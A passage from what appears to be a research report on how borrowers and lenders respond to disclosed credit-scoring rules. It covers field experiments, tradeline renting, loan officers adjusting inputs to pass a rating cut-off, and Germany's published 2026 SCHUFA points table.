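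Each challenge lasted a week. People with months to prepare might find easier ways to change a feature, learn from friends or buy help, but they might also lose interest. The analysis covers only weeks in which a participant had agreed to the challenge and uploaded her data, so it leaves out people who ignored the app. A lender's data would include applicants who ignore its letters, which makes the average response smaller.

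The method would also be hard for a lender to copy, because the lender would have to vary its scoring rule at random, tell applicants about each version and see how their files changed. Björkegren and colleagues show that this can work with one observation per person, as when people apply for a loan only once. But applicants with identical files would then be scored by different rules.

### Student-loan customers shown their FICO score

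Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, followed 406,994 borrowers who were customers of Sallie Mae, an American student loan company. In June 2015, Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO scores on its website, next to two short reasons for the score, such as a limited credit history or an overdue account. Every customer could log in to see this, but the company sent quarterly emails announcing an updated score to only about 90 percent of them, chosen at random. The emails did not contain the score.

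After a year, 17.5 percent of the customers who received no emails had been at least 30 days late on some account in the previous six months. Among those who received emails, the share was 0.7 percentage points lower, and the average score was 0.7 points higher than the other group's 676. In this sample, one more year of credit history is associated with a score about 1.1 points higher, so the emails' effect on scores was equivalent to about eight months of credit history. The emails lifted about one customer in 250 to a score of at least 620, a common minimum for mortgages.

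These averages are small partly because the emails led few people to view their scores. More than half of the customers never opened an email in the first year, and the emails raised the share who viewed their score page by only about 8 percentage points. If the emails worked only by getting people to view the page, the effect on the people they prompted must have been much larger than the average. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that viewing the page cut these people's chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points and raised their scores by 8.2 points.

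The emails might also have reminded people to pay their bills even if they never logged in, which would make these larger figures too high. Two comparisons suggest that reminders were not the main cause. Customers who stopped getting emails after three quarters did as well a year later as those who kept getting them. It also made no difference whether an email mentioned the economic consequences of a low score, described what other customers were doing, or just explained how to log in.

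The response looks more like improvement than gaming. Customers paid more of their bills on time, which is what lenders want. They did not significantly change the share of their credit limits they used, which borrowers can lower by moving debt around. The effect on late payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, but the gain in scores remained. Scores depend partly on past late payments, so they can stay higher for a while after people return to their old habits. A lender that looked only at scores would then think the improvement had lasted longer than it did.

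Almost half of the reduction in late payments came from customers who started with scores between 600 and 638, the second-lowest tenth of the sample. The emails reduced late payments by 3.2 percentage points in this group and by an average of 0.4 in the other nine groups. Scores also rose most in this group, but the differences between groups were smaller. Late payments fell much less among customers in the lowest tenth, perhaps because their problems were more serious. Two-thirds of their overdue accounts were already at least 90 days late. For a lender with a threshold of 620, the people most likely to respond would therefore be close to the threshold, where a small change in score can change the decision.

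The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the two reasons, since customers saw them on the same page. In a survey that fewer than 1 percent of customers answered, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying what would improve their credit. Learning that their score was lower than they had thought may have mattered more to them than learning why.

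### Warnings and credit-builder loans

Other trials also found that people respond more to bad news about their own credit than to general information. Homonoff and colleagues describe an experiment by Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Muggenburg (2017) that tried several messages about credit. Only a warning that highlighted the borrower's low score affected behaviour. In another trial, Bracha and Meier (2019) sent reminders that mentioned creditworthiness, and only people with the lowest scores improved. Giving people out-of-date information about their credit may also have had unintended effects.

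In two field experiments reported in *What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, borrowers who received a warning about credit reporting had default rates 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points lower than others. The warning reduced defaults by about as much whether borrowers received it before or after they took the loan, so it seems to have changed how people repaid rather than who chose to borrow. It also increased the number of people who took a loan. The change in repayment is concept shift in the lender's favour, so a model fitted to earlier loans would overestimate these borrowers' risk. The warning described the consequences of borrowers' behaviour rather than how a score works, which may be why it gave them little to game.

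Credit-builder loans, which some people take only to have something on record, went less well. In *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) randomly encouraged some people to take one. On average, the encouragement had no effect on credit scores, but people who already had loans did worse and people without any did better. According to Burke and colleagues, the extra monthly payment led some borrowers to fall behind on existing debts.

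The same trial also offers rare evidence of how such products affect a lender's data. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports that scores predicted as well as before. People who chose to take the loan later improved their scores compared with people who didn't. Since the loan had no effect on average, their credit would probably have improved anyway. Their decision to take it therefore gave lenders accurate information about them, even when the loan itself didn't help them. This fits the simulation in the Kenya appendix in which gaming improves prediction if the right people find it easier. The trial can't show what would happen if every rejected applicant were advised to take such a loan, because lenders could then infer much less from the decision.

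*Digital Financial Education and Consumer Credit Behaviour* (Atkinson and Di Girolamo, 2026), a trial registered in April, may provide more results. It compares ways of delivering financial education and has changes in credit scores as a main outcome. The researchers plan to measure outcomes about three months after the education, which is soon enough to see balances fall but too soon to learn much about defaults.

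None of these trials randomly varied the reasons that a lender gave for refusing someone. The FICO experiment comes closest, but its participants already had loans and all of them could see the same kind of page. A lender could run such a trial with little change to its routine, because the CFPB accepts more than one method of choosing the principal reasons, and different methods can put different reasons first. The lender could assign the methods at random and compare what refused applicants did next. Eventually, it could also compare how well applicants repaid their loans if they returned and were approved.

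### Why the responses differed

The Kenyan participants had a clear reason to respond because they could earn up to $10 within a week, and those who saw the formula knew what each call or text was worth. Sallie Mae offered its customers no reward, and they could expect only a modest benefit from a higher score. Homonoff and colleagues cite research in which, for people with scores between 600 and 700, 10 more points was associated with an interest rate about a third of a percentage point lower on new credit cards. At that rate, a gain of 8.2 points would save someone who owes $2,000 on a new card about $5 a year. She would gain much more if those points took her past the threshold for a mortgage, but the emails didn't give any lender's threshold.

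Money alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Kenyans who didn't see the formula could earn the same rewards and still mostly changed the wrong things. The Americans saw only two reasons, without points or a formula, yet they changed the right thing. They could probably have guessed that late payments lower a credit score, whereas few people would guess that sending texts makes them look poor. Exact disclosure therefore matters most for features whose connection to the outcome isn't obvious. These features are often only proxies, so people who respond to them are likely to be gaming the score.

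The effort required also differed. A participant in Kenya could send 14 fewer texts without giving up anything important, but paying every bill on time takes money each month. Some households have little left over, as shown by the borrowers who fell behind after taking a credit-builder loan. Customers in the lowest tenth of FICO scores may have wanted to respond as much as those in the next tenth but been unable to.

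Marta's card balance can belong to either situation, depending on whether she pays it down by working extra shifts or by borrowing from her brother. If her lender published the exact balance at which she would gain 45 points, she would know her target as precisely as the Kenyan participants did. Sallie Mae's customers had no such target, and their use of their credit limits hardly changed.

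## Observation: scoring rules that borrowers learned

In those experiments, researchers decided who would learn what. Outside experiments, people have learned scoring rules from advertisements, newspapers and their own repeated attempts. The table lists four cases that researchers or regulators have documented.

| Where | Who adapted | How they knew the rule | Did the research compare later defaults? |
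|---|---|---|---|
| Paid authorised-user accounts, United States | Borrowers and the companies that served them | Advertisements and common knowledge about credit scores | No |
| Phone loans, Kenya and Tanzania | Borrowers | Hints from lenders, the press, trial and error | No |
| A bank's rating model, Europe | Loan officers | A known cut-off and repeated attempts | Yes, over 12 months |
| Subprime mortgages, United States | Lenders | They knew which facts investors saw | Yes, over 24 months |

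The evidence on defaults is therefore strongest for cases where insiders, rather than borrowers, adapted. None of this research compares people who received an explanation with similar people who didn't, so it shows how people use what they know about a rule but not how much of that knowledge came from an explanation.

### Renting a good credit history

An authorised user is someone who may spend on another person's card account without being liable for the debt. American credit scores came to count these accounts partly because of complaints from married women, who couldn't get credit when lenders reported shared accounts only in the husband's name. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report a spouse who is an authorised user and to consider the account when that spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally report all authorised users without marking which ones are spouses,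 so scores that must count spouses' accounts also count those of every other authorised user.

*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how tradeline renting, the clear case of gaming mentioned earlier, grew out of this. Starting in 2007, companies sold people with poor credit a place on a stranger's account and passed part of the fee to the cardholder. The buyer gets no card or account number.

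Credit files don't show who paid to be added to someone else's card account, so Avery and colleagues calculated how much a buyer's score could rise. They used 232,467 credit records from June 2003 and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and give a person's rank in the population. They added the same card account to every record. It was opened in March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

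The average score rose by 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9, and people with at most two accounts of their own went from 44.6 to 64.0. About half of the subprime borrowers with so few accounts moved into a better risk category, but only 7.9 percent of those with two or more recent delinquencies moved up to the next category. A rented account thus raises the score much more for someone with a short history than for someone with a bad one. Some of those who gain most may be careful newcomers who had scored low for lack of information.

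These figures are close to an upper limit, because Avery and colleagues chose an unusually old account with an unusually high limit. They didn't estimate how many people buy places, and lacked the data to check whether buyers default more often than others with the same score. They mention a 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorised-user accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. But more than a third of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had such an account, nearly all of them presumably through family, so finding some among defaulters is weak evidence that buyers default more often.

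The sellers' own claims are no better as evidence. In March 2020 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement with BoostMyScore, a Colorado company that had charged between $325 and $4,000 and promised gains of 100 to 120 points within six weeks. The agency called the promises unfounded. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020) reports that, according to the complaint, most mortgage underwriters disregard rented accounts. A buyer could therefore raise her score and still not get the mortgage.

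The same complaint put the company's revenue since 2015 at more than $6.6 million. If all of it came from fees in the advertised range, the company made about 1,700 to 20,000 sales. Fair Isaac estimated in 2008 that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users, so one seller of this size could hardly change the predictive value of such accounts in a national scoring model. But closing a seller doesn't remove the supply of accounts. In *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*, Rhode quotes a later FTC complaint about another credit-repair business. According to the complaint, that business bought BoostMyScore's list of 220 willing cardholders, with 524 accounts between them, in December 2019 for $152,500, or about $290 an account.

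Similar caution applies to score gains from coaching apps and from services that let people add rent and phone bills to their files. People who already pay these bills on time have the most reason to opt in. Their scores may rise, and may well become more accurate, without any change in how they pay. To learn whether to trust the gain, a lender would have to compare later defaults among people with equal scores, with and without the added bills.

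### How FICO responded

In 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. Several banks objected. According to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, they relied on the FICO score to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's credit, and said they wouldn't use a version without these accounts. In July 2008 Fair Isaac (2008) said it would restore the accounts but reduce the effect of tampering, using a method it was seeking to patent.

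The company acted within about a year of the trade's appearance, probably before a model builder could have seen how the buyers repaid. It anticipated the response, as recommended in the theory of strategic classification, instead of waiting for bad loans and refitting. But a Fair Isaac vice-president told American Banker that abuse remained possible, because nobody can tell from a file whether an authorised user is a relative or a stranger. He also said the change would limit how much genuine family members could raise their scores. Honest borrowers lose points here for the same reason as people who had always kept low balances in the earlier card-balance example.

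Avery and colleagues estimated the effect of a complete ban by rebuilding their model without authorised-user accounts. People who had such accounts lost only 0.3 points on average, but those with at most two accounts of their own lost 5.2. The model also became very slightly worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones, so authorised-user accounts carried some information, at least in 2003, before the paid trade began. Avery and colleagues suggest this may be because a relative who shares an account may also help with money later. That reason would not apply to a stranger who rents one out.

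A father who adds his daughter to an old card without letting her use it changes her file exactly as a stranger paid to add her would. Many families provide for free what the companies were selling. In the 2003 records, 39.5 percent of white people had an authorised-user account, compared with 19.9 percent of Black people.

### Saving for a bigger phone loan

M-Shwari is a Kenyan bank account that people open and use entirely by phone. Commercial Bank of Africa and the phone company Safaricom launched it in November 2012, and it offers savings and 30-day loans. Customers can look up their loan limit in a menu. *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay, 2015) reports that the bank didn't tell customers what determined the limit and kept changing the requirements. The bank did tell them that repaying early might raise their limit. Repaying early doesn't reduce the 7.5 percent fee, so the main reasons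 to do it are a higher limit and the chance to borrow again sooner.

McCaffrey, Obiero and colleagues (2013) interviewed some customers shortly after the launch and found widespread confusion about how the system set limits. Customers had deposited 2.8 billion shillings, about $32 million, in the first three months. McCaffrey and colleagues thought that much of this might be people depositing and withdrawing money to see how the algorithm reacted. Björkegren and colleagues report that, in a later survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts.

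Whether this is gaming depends on what the customer does with the money. If she deposits 1,000 shillings and leaves them there for three months, she has a reserve for the week when a loan falls due, which is improvement. If she deposits and withdraws the same 1,000 shillings five times, she has made 5,000 shillings of deposits but has no reserve. This takes only a few minutes, and moving money between M-Shwari and her mobile wallet is free. A scoring rule that counted deposits would reward the repeated transfers, while one that used the average balance would not.

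The published totals fit either explanation. By the end of 2014, customers had deposited about $1.5 billion since the launch, and $45 million, or 3 percent, was still in the accounts. Repeated testing would produce a ratio like that, but so would ordinary saving by people who need their money again within days.

Scoring on M-Shwari didn't obviously get worse as customers adapted. The bank built its first scorecard from the records of people who had taken small advances of phone credit, and 6.1 percent of the early loans went bad. It built the second from the behaviour of M-Shwari customers, some of whom were presumably already trying to raise their limits. By the end of 2014, the share of bad loans had fallen to 2.2 percent. These are the bank's own figures, and the customer base grew enormously in the meantime, so they can't show how much customers gamed the scoring or what that cost the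 bank. The bank also ran an experiment with people its scorecard would have rejected. As a group they were twice as risky as other customers, but Cook and McKay report that further analysis identified enough acceptable borrowers among them for the bank to offer limits to another million people.

National statistics don't settle the matter. Gubbins and Totolo (2025) note in *Digital Credit in Kenya* that bad loans rose from 4.35 to 9.34 percent of Kenyan bank lending between the end of 2011 and the end of 2016. But bad loans rose at all ten of the largest banks, including those that did little phone lending, and phone loans made up a small part of the total value. Banks publish only overall figures, and app-based lenders such as Tala and Branch didn't have to report loan performance publicly.

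There is also a hint of improvement from Tanzania, where an experiment sent customers of a similar product, M-Pawa, text-message lessons on saving and borrowing. CGAP's *Can Digital Savings Reduce Risks in Digital Credit?* takes the findings as a sign that savings accounts can support better borrowing. However, the lessons covered borrowing as well as saving, and they taught good habits rather than a scoring rule. Customers who save because it helps them manage may behave differently from those who save only until their limit goes up.

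Advice on raising loan limits circulates even though the scoring rule is secret. Newsline's *How to Increase Your M-Shwari Limit in 2026* tells Kenyan readers to repay on time, save often and use mobile money frequently. Another Kenyan outlet published a guide titled *How to game mobile money lenders to increase your loan limit*. If a lender now published the same three tips, most of the change in borrowers' behavior might already have happened. Publishing exact weights could have more effect, since the Kenyan participants who saw a formula changed things that the others hadn't guessed mattered.

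### Loan officers who could try again

Unlike American credit bureaus and Kenyan lenders, a large European bank recorded what an applicant's data looked like before someone adjusted them. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies 242,011 of the bank's consumer loan applications from between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, expenses, assets and debts, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. It automatically rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off. The officer couldn't overrule a rejection, but she could change the entries and request a new rating.

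In effect, the officers had a score simulator and knew the threshold. They also had a reason to use both, since their bonus of up to a quarter of their salary depended on how much they lent and not on whether borrowers repaid. In one case, an applicant for €4,000 had €23,000 of debt and a rating of 12, one step too high to qualify. The officer increased the monthly income entered for him by €50 and reduced the debt to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. She then tried a debt of €19,000, but the rating missed the cut-off again, so she went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

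Some repeated attempts must have been honest corrections of typing errors. Two comparisons help separate these from manipulation, one based on a change in the bank's cut-off and the other on defaults. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 and left the officers' targets unchanged. If officers were only correcting errors, we would not expect the extra attempts to move with the cut-off, but they did.

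| Period | Average attempts, first rating at the cut-off | Average attempts, first rating one step worse | Defaults at the cut-off after one or two attempts | Defaults at the cut-off after three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 14, 2008 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Cut-off 11, from 2009 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The last two columns describe borrowers with the same final rating, so the difference between them is concept shift. Berg and colleagues found it only at the cut-off. Defaults were also higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession, and when the changes lowered an applicant's debts or expenses. Debts and expenses are the easiest entries to falsify because an officer can leave something out, whereas an officer needs a document to add income.

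This is the clearest case of gaming with known results. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also finds that manipulation was widespread, and that officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

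The bank might have struggled to discover this from its ordinary data, because its official systems kept only the last set of entries for each application. Berg and colleagues found the earlier entries in a risk-management system that the bank rarely used. A model refitted on the official records would treat the man in the example as someone with €10,000 of debt. If borrowers like him defaulted often, the next version would give worse ratings to people who really owed €10,000.

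The implications for explanations to applicants are less clear. An officer handled 43 applications on average during the study and saw the result of each attempt at once, while Marta waited eight months for her second try. Officers could also change a number without any change in the applicant's circumstances. In both respects they were more like a company that advises thousands of borrowers than a borrower with a letter. The records also can't show whose idea each change was, since some applicants may have "remembered" a lower debt after the officer told them how close they were to the cut-off. The moving cut-off isolates the effect of the threshold but not the effect of being told about it, because there were no officers without instant feedback for comparison.

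### Lenders who knew what investors saw

In the American mortgage market, the lenders themselves adapted. When a lender securitises its mortgages, it sells them in bundles to investors, who bear most of the losses. Investors saw a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as that the borrower expected to lose his job or that the valuation was inflated.

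Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that as securitisation spread, lenders had a growing incentive to make loans that looked good on the facts investors saw, even when other facts about the borrower were unfavourable. In an invented example, 100 applicants have the same score and want the same size of loan, but 80 have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default, while 20 have insecure jobs and a 40 percent chance. One lender keeps its loans, so it interviews everyone and refuses the 20, and 5 percent of its borrowers default. Another lender sells its loans, so it skips the interviews and accepts all 100, and 12 percent default. A model trained on the first lender's loans would predict a default rate of 5 percent for the second lender's loans too.

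*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), an earlier version of the study, tested this on securitised subprime mortgages. It fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used the model to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6 percent of loans made in 2004 would default, and 13.9 percent did. The errors grew with each successive year's loans. They were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and larger for loans with few documents than for loans with full records of income and assets, as one would expect if the missing information came from interviews.

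Falling house prices can't explain all of the error, since the model also predicted too few defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and allowed for later changes in house prices, about half of the error remained. Securitisation may not explain all of that half, because subprime lending may have changed in other ways too. But when they fitted a model to the earliest loans with few documents and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation began to grow rapidly, the average error was close to zero.

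People with the same file defaulted more often because lenders had stopped turning some of them away. No applicant had to change her file or learn anything about the rule, so this was neither gaming nor improvement by borrowers. But to a lender watching only scores and repayments, it would look like gaming. A lender that saw this pattern after publishing an explanation would first have to check whether its own staff, or the brokers who send it applicants, had changed whom they let through.

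Refitting the mortgage model on all the loans up to 2005 cut its average error for loans made in 2006 from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points, which is still large. Lenders refitting the model at the time would have done worse, because they wouldn't have had all this data. Rajan and colleagues counted defaults over two years, so the results of loans made in 2005 weren't complete until 2007, after lenders had made the 2006 loans.

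## A case: Germany's published credit score

Since 17 March 2026, people in Germany have been able to look up how the credit bureau SCHUFA scores them and add up the points themselves, whereas Kenyan phone borrowers had to guess how their lenders set loan limits. SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score. The bureau holds data on about 68 million people and receives some 340,000 company inquiries a day, according to Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, so a very large number of people have reason to respond.

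### Twelve criteria in place of about 250

Huertas describes the system that the new score replaces in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA used about 250 pieces of data and produced separate scores for six industries. Consumers saw a different score, the "basic score", which did not match the ones companies used. In 2022 SCHUFA introduced a score simulator, but Basic Thinking (2022) described it as superficial.

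The new score has twelve criteria and is the same for every industry. Huertas lists "influenceability" among the principles behind it, so SCHUFA wants people to be able to change their scores. SCHUFA published the whole points table eight months before it had to disclose even the strongest influences on its score. Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, dates that duty to 20 November 2026.

SCHUFA also wanted its score to reflect changes in how people shop. It explains that in the old scores, each credit card request made through a comparison website led to a separate inquiry. As more people compared offers, an inquiry presumably became a weaker sign of money trouble. SCHUFA now counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, and has cut their weight from 40 percent in its old bank score to about 20 percent. People caused this drift by looking for cheaper cards, not by adapting to the formula, which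 they didn't know.

The table shows how people earn points. The rows on credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining terms come from Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, and the others come from SCHUFA's own descriptions.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | none: 264; settled: 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two |
| Bank inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, last 12 months | none: 117; one: 82; two: 44; three or more: 0 |
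| Inquiries from other companies, last 12 months | none or one: 99; two: 71; three: 40; four or more: 0 |
| Time at current address | under 7 months: 0; 7 months: 6; 10 years: 63; 15 years: 75; 20 years: 94 |
| Age of oldest credit card | no card: 24; under 6 months: 0; 6 months: 14; 1 year: 23; 5 years: 59; 10 years: 74; 15 years: 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | no contract: 18; under 3 months: 0; 3 months: 3; 1 year: 12; 4 years: 23; 10 years: 49; 20 years: 69 |
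| Instalment loans taken out, last 12 months | none: 66; three or more: 0 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | no loan, or up to 3 years: 61; over 6 years: 0 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | yes: 55; no: 0 |
| Identity check reported to SCHUFA | yes: 38; no: 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | no credit line, or over 2 years: 36; under 1 year: 0 |
| Instalment loan status | repaid: 19; never had one: 9; open or ended badly: 0 |

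The highest values add up to 999, and the lowest possible score is 100. SCHUFA calculates no score for minors, people with an unpaid default or people it has too little information about.

SCHUFA's explanation is closer to the full formula than to the other four forms compared earlier, but it leaves out the threshold because each company sets its own. SCHUFA does sort scores into classes such as "good" and "excellent", which Huertas says correspond to lenders' risk categories. People who don't know a lender's threshold may therefore aim for the next class up.

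Consumers and companies don't always see the same number yet. In September 2026, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reported on an investigation that found SCHUFA also works with scores that consumers can't see. SCHUFA defended itself against the criticism, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). The old industry scores also remain available until the end of 2028. About a quarter of companies used the new score at its launch, and Jäger reports that SCHUFA expected half to do so by the end of 2026. Retailers have switched faster than banks, which Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) attributes to banking regulation.

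Until a bank switches to the new score, the published table can mislead the bank's applicants. If someone compares five credit cards within four weeks, the new score counts one inquiry, but the old bank score could count five and may give each one more weight.

### Taking a first credit card

Suppose a woman has no credit card, and no bank has inquired about her in the past year. SCHUFA gives her 24 points for the first criterion, because it sees no credit risk from a card if she doesn't have one, and 117 for the second. She then takes out her first card, and nothing else in her file changes. SCHUFA treats the bank's inquiry and the new contract as one event.

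| Time since she got the card | Oldest card | Bank inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 | 117 | 141 |
| At once | 0 | 82 | 82 |
| 6 months | 14 | 82 | 96 |
| 1 year | 23 | 117 | 140 |
| 5 years | 59 | 117 | 176 |
| 10 years | 74 | 117 | 191 |
| 15 years | 81 | 117 | 198 |

The card lowers her score by 59 points at first. After a year the inquiry no longer counts, but her score is still one point below where it started. She has to keep the card for about two years to return to her starting score, and for fifteen years to gain 57 points.

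Opening a new card therefore won't quickly raise a borrower's score. If she reads that old cards earn 81 points and opens a new one a month before applying for a car loan, her score will fall. She would also find it harder than an American to benefit from someone else's credit history, at least with current accounts, because SCHUFA ignores those that a person can use but doesn't hold.

The calculation assumes that she already has an older bank contract and that SCHUFA knows her identity. Someone new to banking would start with 18 points for having no bank contract and none for an identity check. SCHUFA explains that a credit card counts as a bank contract, so she would lose those 18 points. But the bank would have to check her identity, and SCHUFA adds 38 points once it receives a report of the check. Her total on the four criteria would fall from 159 to 120, then reach 190 after a year.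 A newcomer would therefore gain points from a first card within a year, assuming that SCHUFA already knew enough to score her before she got it.

### Which points are easy to get

The next table sorts the criteria by how easily people can change them and whether changing them is likely to affect repayment. The numbers in brackets are the maximum points. The sorting is a judgement, since SCHUFA mostly describes statistical associations and doesn't test what happens when people change their behaviour.

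| | Probably affects repayment | Probably has little direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to change within a year | New instalment loans (66), newest credit line (36) | Bank inquiries (117), other inquiries (99), identity check (38) |
| Slow or expensive to change | Payment defaults (264), remaining loan term (61), loan status (19) | Address (94), oldest card (81), oldest bank contract (69), mortgage (55) |

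The criteria most open to gaming, in the top right, account for 254 of the 999 points, nearly all of them for inquiries. Someone with three bank inquiries and four from other companies could gain 216 points within a year by applying for nothing and paying online shops in advance. She doesn't control this completely, because each company decides whether to inquire and may do so if a customer is new or orders unusually often, according to SCHUFA.

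This could make her score misleading, but people who badly need money may be unable to go a year without applying for credit. If so, a year without inquiries would still be a good sign even when everyone knows the rule. Gaming similarly improved prediction in one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations.

None of the twelve criteria measures card balances, so Marta would gain nothing in Germany by paying down her cards with her brother's money. But if she had one instalment loan with seven years left and repaid it with his money, she would gain 61 points for the remaining term and 19 for loan status, a total of 80, while still owing as much as before. The bottom left of the table is therefore safe from gaming only to the extent that people repay with their own money.

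The largest criterion, payment defaults, is also the hardest to fake. SCHUFA gives no score to someone with an unpaid default and keeps a settled one on file for three years. A person who settles a debt gets a score again immediately but recovers the last 112 points only when the entry is deleted.

The criteria in the bottom right give points for circumstances that accompany reliable payment but don't necessarily cause it. SCHUFA reports that people who moved recently are more likely to have trouble paying. It gives points for a mortgage because banks check mortgage borrowers thoroughly and these borrowers usually have stable finances. It gives the same 55 points to people who guarantee somebody else's mortgage. If Marta guaranteed her brother's mortgage, her score would rise even though she had become liable for his debt.

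SCHUFA advises people to pay bills on time, take one large loan instead of several small ones, keep financial products for a long time and group their applications within a 28-day period. Paying on time makes someone a better borrower, while grouping applications changes only how many are counted. One large loan may be easier to keep track of than three small ones, but the borrower owes the same amount, and she gets no points for the remaining term if the loan runs for more than six years.

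### People whose lives change

SCHUFA rewards long histories, which makes its score harder to game quickly but also takes points from people who haven't gamed anything. For example, a woman might move for a better job after ten years at one address and replace her only bank account, which is twenty years old, with a cheaper one. If SCHUFA stops counting the closed account, she loses 63 points for her address, 69 for her oldest bank contract and 35 for the new inquiry, a total of 167, although she pays her bills as before and may now earn more.

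Her new internet, phone and electricity providers may inquire about her too, as may a shop that sells her a bed on invoice. If these four inquiries arrive over several months, she loses all 99 points for that criterion, but if they arrive within 28 days, they count as one and she loses nothing. Someone who has read the rules can keep the 99 points by arranging everything within that period, while an equally reliable person who hasn't read them and spreads the inquiries out looks riskier for up to a year.

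### Complaints and SCHUFA's replies

In June 2026, the consumer federation vzbv analysed cases that people had brought to Germany's consumer advice centres between March and May. Some people had lost points in the changeover even though their finances and payment habits hadn't changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available money and no debts received 695 points. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA treated normal features of his age, such as a short history at his address and with his bank, as risks.

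Some people felt forced to choose contracts and providers with their score in mind. This is an early sign that people are adapting, and it could cost them money without making them more reliable. If someone protects her points by keeping a bank account that costs €10 a month more than another, she has €120 less a year for her bills. This cost resembles the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe.

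People may also avoid changes that would not lower their scores. One man complained that SCHUFA deducted points because he regularly compared offers and switched providers. Under the published table, one inquiry a year from a phone or electricity company has no effect, but one for a new bank account takes off 35 points.

The federation warns that these cases do not show how common such problems are, either among people seeking advice or in the whole population. Advisers selected the cases for being especially striking. The cases also describe what people felt they had to do, which may differ from what they did.

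SCHUFA has answered several of the criticisms. According to the federation, it says it is working on the problem of people losing points when they switch accounts. On young people, Jäger reports SCHUFA's reply that two-thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds have a "good" or "excellent" score and that scores can improve quickly. Huertas reports SCHUFA's figures that 83 percent of people stayed in the same class after the change, 9 percent moved up and 8 percent moved down, most commonly from "excellent" to "good". The figures suggest that large drops were unusual, but a change of class can matter a lot to someone applying for a loan.

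Some complainants couldn't find out why their score had changed, although SCHUFA says anyone can calculate the new one without statistical knowledge. Both can be true because a person can add up her new points but can't calculate what she would have needed for the same result under the old industry scores, which SCHUFA describes only by the types of data in them.

### What people knew at the start

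The day after the launch, Fiedler (2026) reported in *SCHUFA-Score* on a survey by Verivox, a German comparison website. Most respondents had never looked up their score. Only about one in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA assesses people, and on average respondents misjudged more than half of the statements. Many wrongly believed that a high income or savings would raise their score, and few knew that a mortgage could.

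These mistakes matter for the lender's data. Someone who saves money because she thinks it will raise her score becomes better able to repay, although SCHUFA never sees the savings. If she reads the table, she may try to limit credit inquiries instead. Understanding the score more accurately can therefore leave her less able to repay than her mistake would have. Jäger notes that many banks also check income and expenses themselves, which may limit the damage.

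The survey describes what people knew when the table was new, so it could serve as a baseline for later surveys. It also gives a reason to expect borrowers to respond slowly. Even the emails in the American FICO experiment led few extra customers to check their scores. But people can act on SCHUFA's table without reading it. SCHUFA's partner bonify offers customers tips for better credit, and guides such as Jäger's pass the points on.

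### What repayment data can't show yet

SCHUFA says the new score predicts well and that companies' tests confirmed this, but Huertas gives no error rates. Companies have been able to test and use the score since April 2025. Tests need borrowers whose outcomes are already known, so these tests must have relied largely on people who had no points table to follow. They can show that the twelve criteria worked at the start, but not whether the criteria will keep working now that people know them.

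The answer for loans will take years. Lenders usually judge a loan after 18 to 24 months, which for a loan made in March 2026 falls between September 2027 and March 2028. Some responses will take longer to show up. A person who took her first card at the launch won't gain from it until about March 2028. If she then gets a loan, the lender will learn the outcome between September 2029 and March 2030.

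Online shops may produce the first useful results. A company can report an unpaid bill after sending two written reminders, the first at least four weeks before the report, so defaults on purchases can appear within a few months. Retailers were also quicker to adopt the new score. However, someone who fails to pay for shoes may behave differently with a car loan.

More defaults after the launch wouldn't prove that people had gamed the score, because first negative entries were already rising. According to a *Handelsblatt* article republished by BIIA, a trade association, 325,000 people received their first negative entry in the first half of 2025, 14 percent more than a year earlier. By the end of 2025, still before the launch, 8.1 percent of adults had at least one negative entry, according to the news report *Schufa* (2026).

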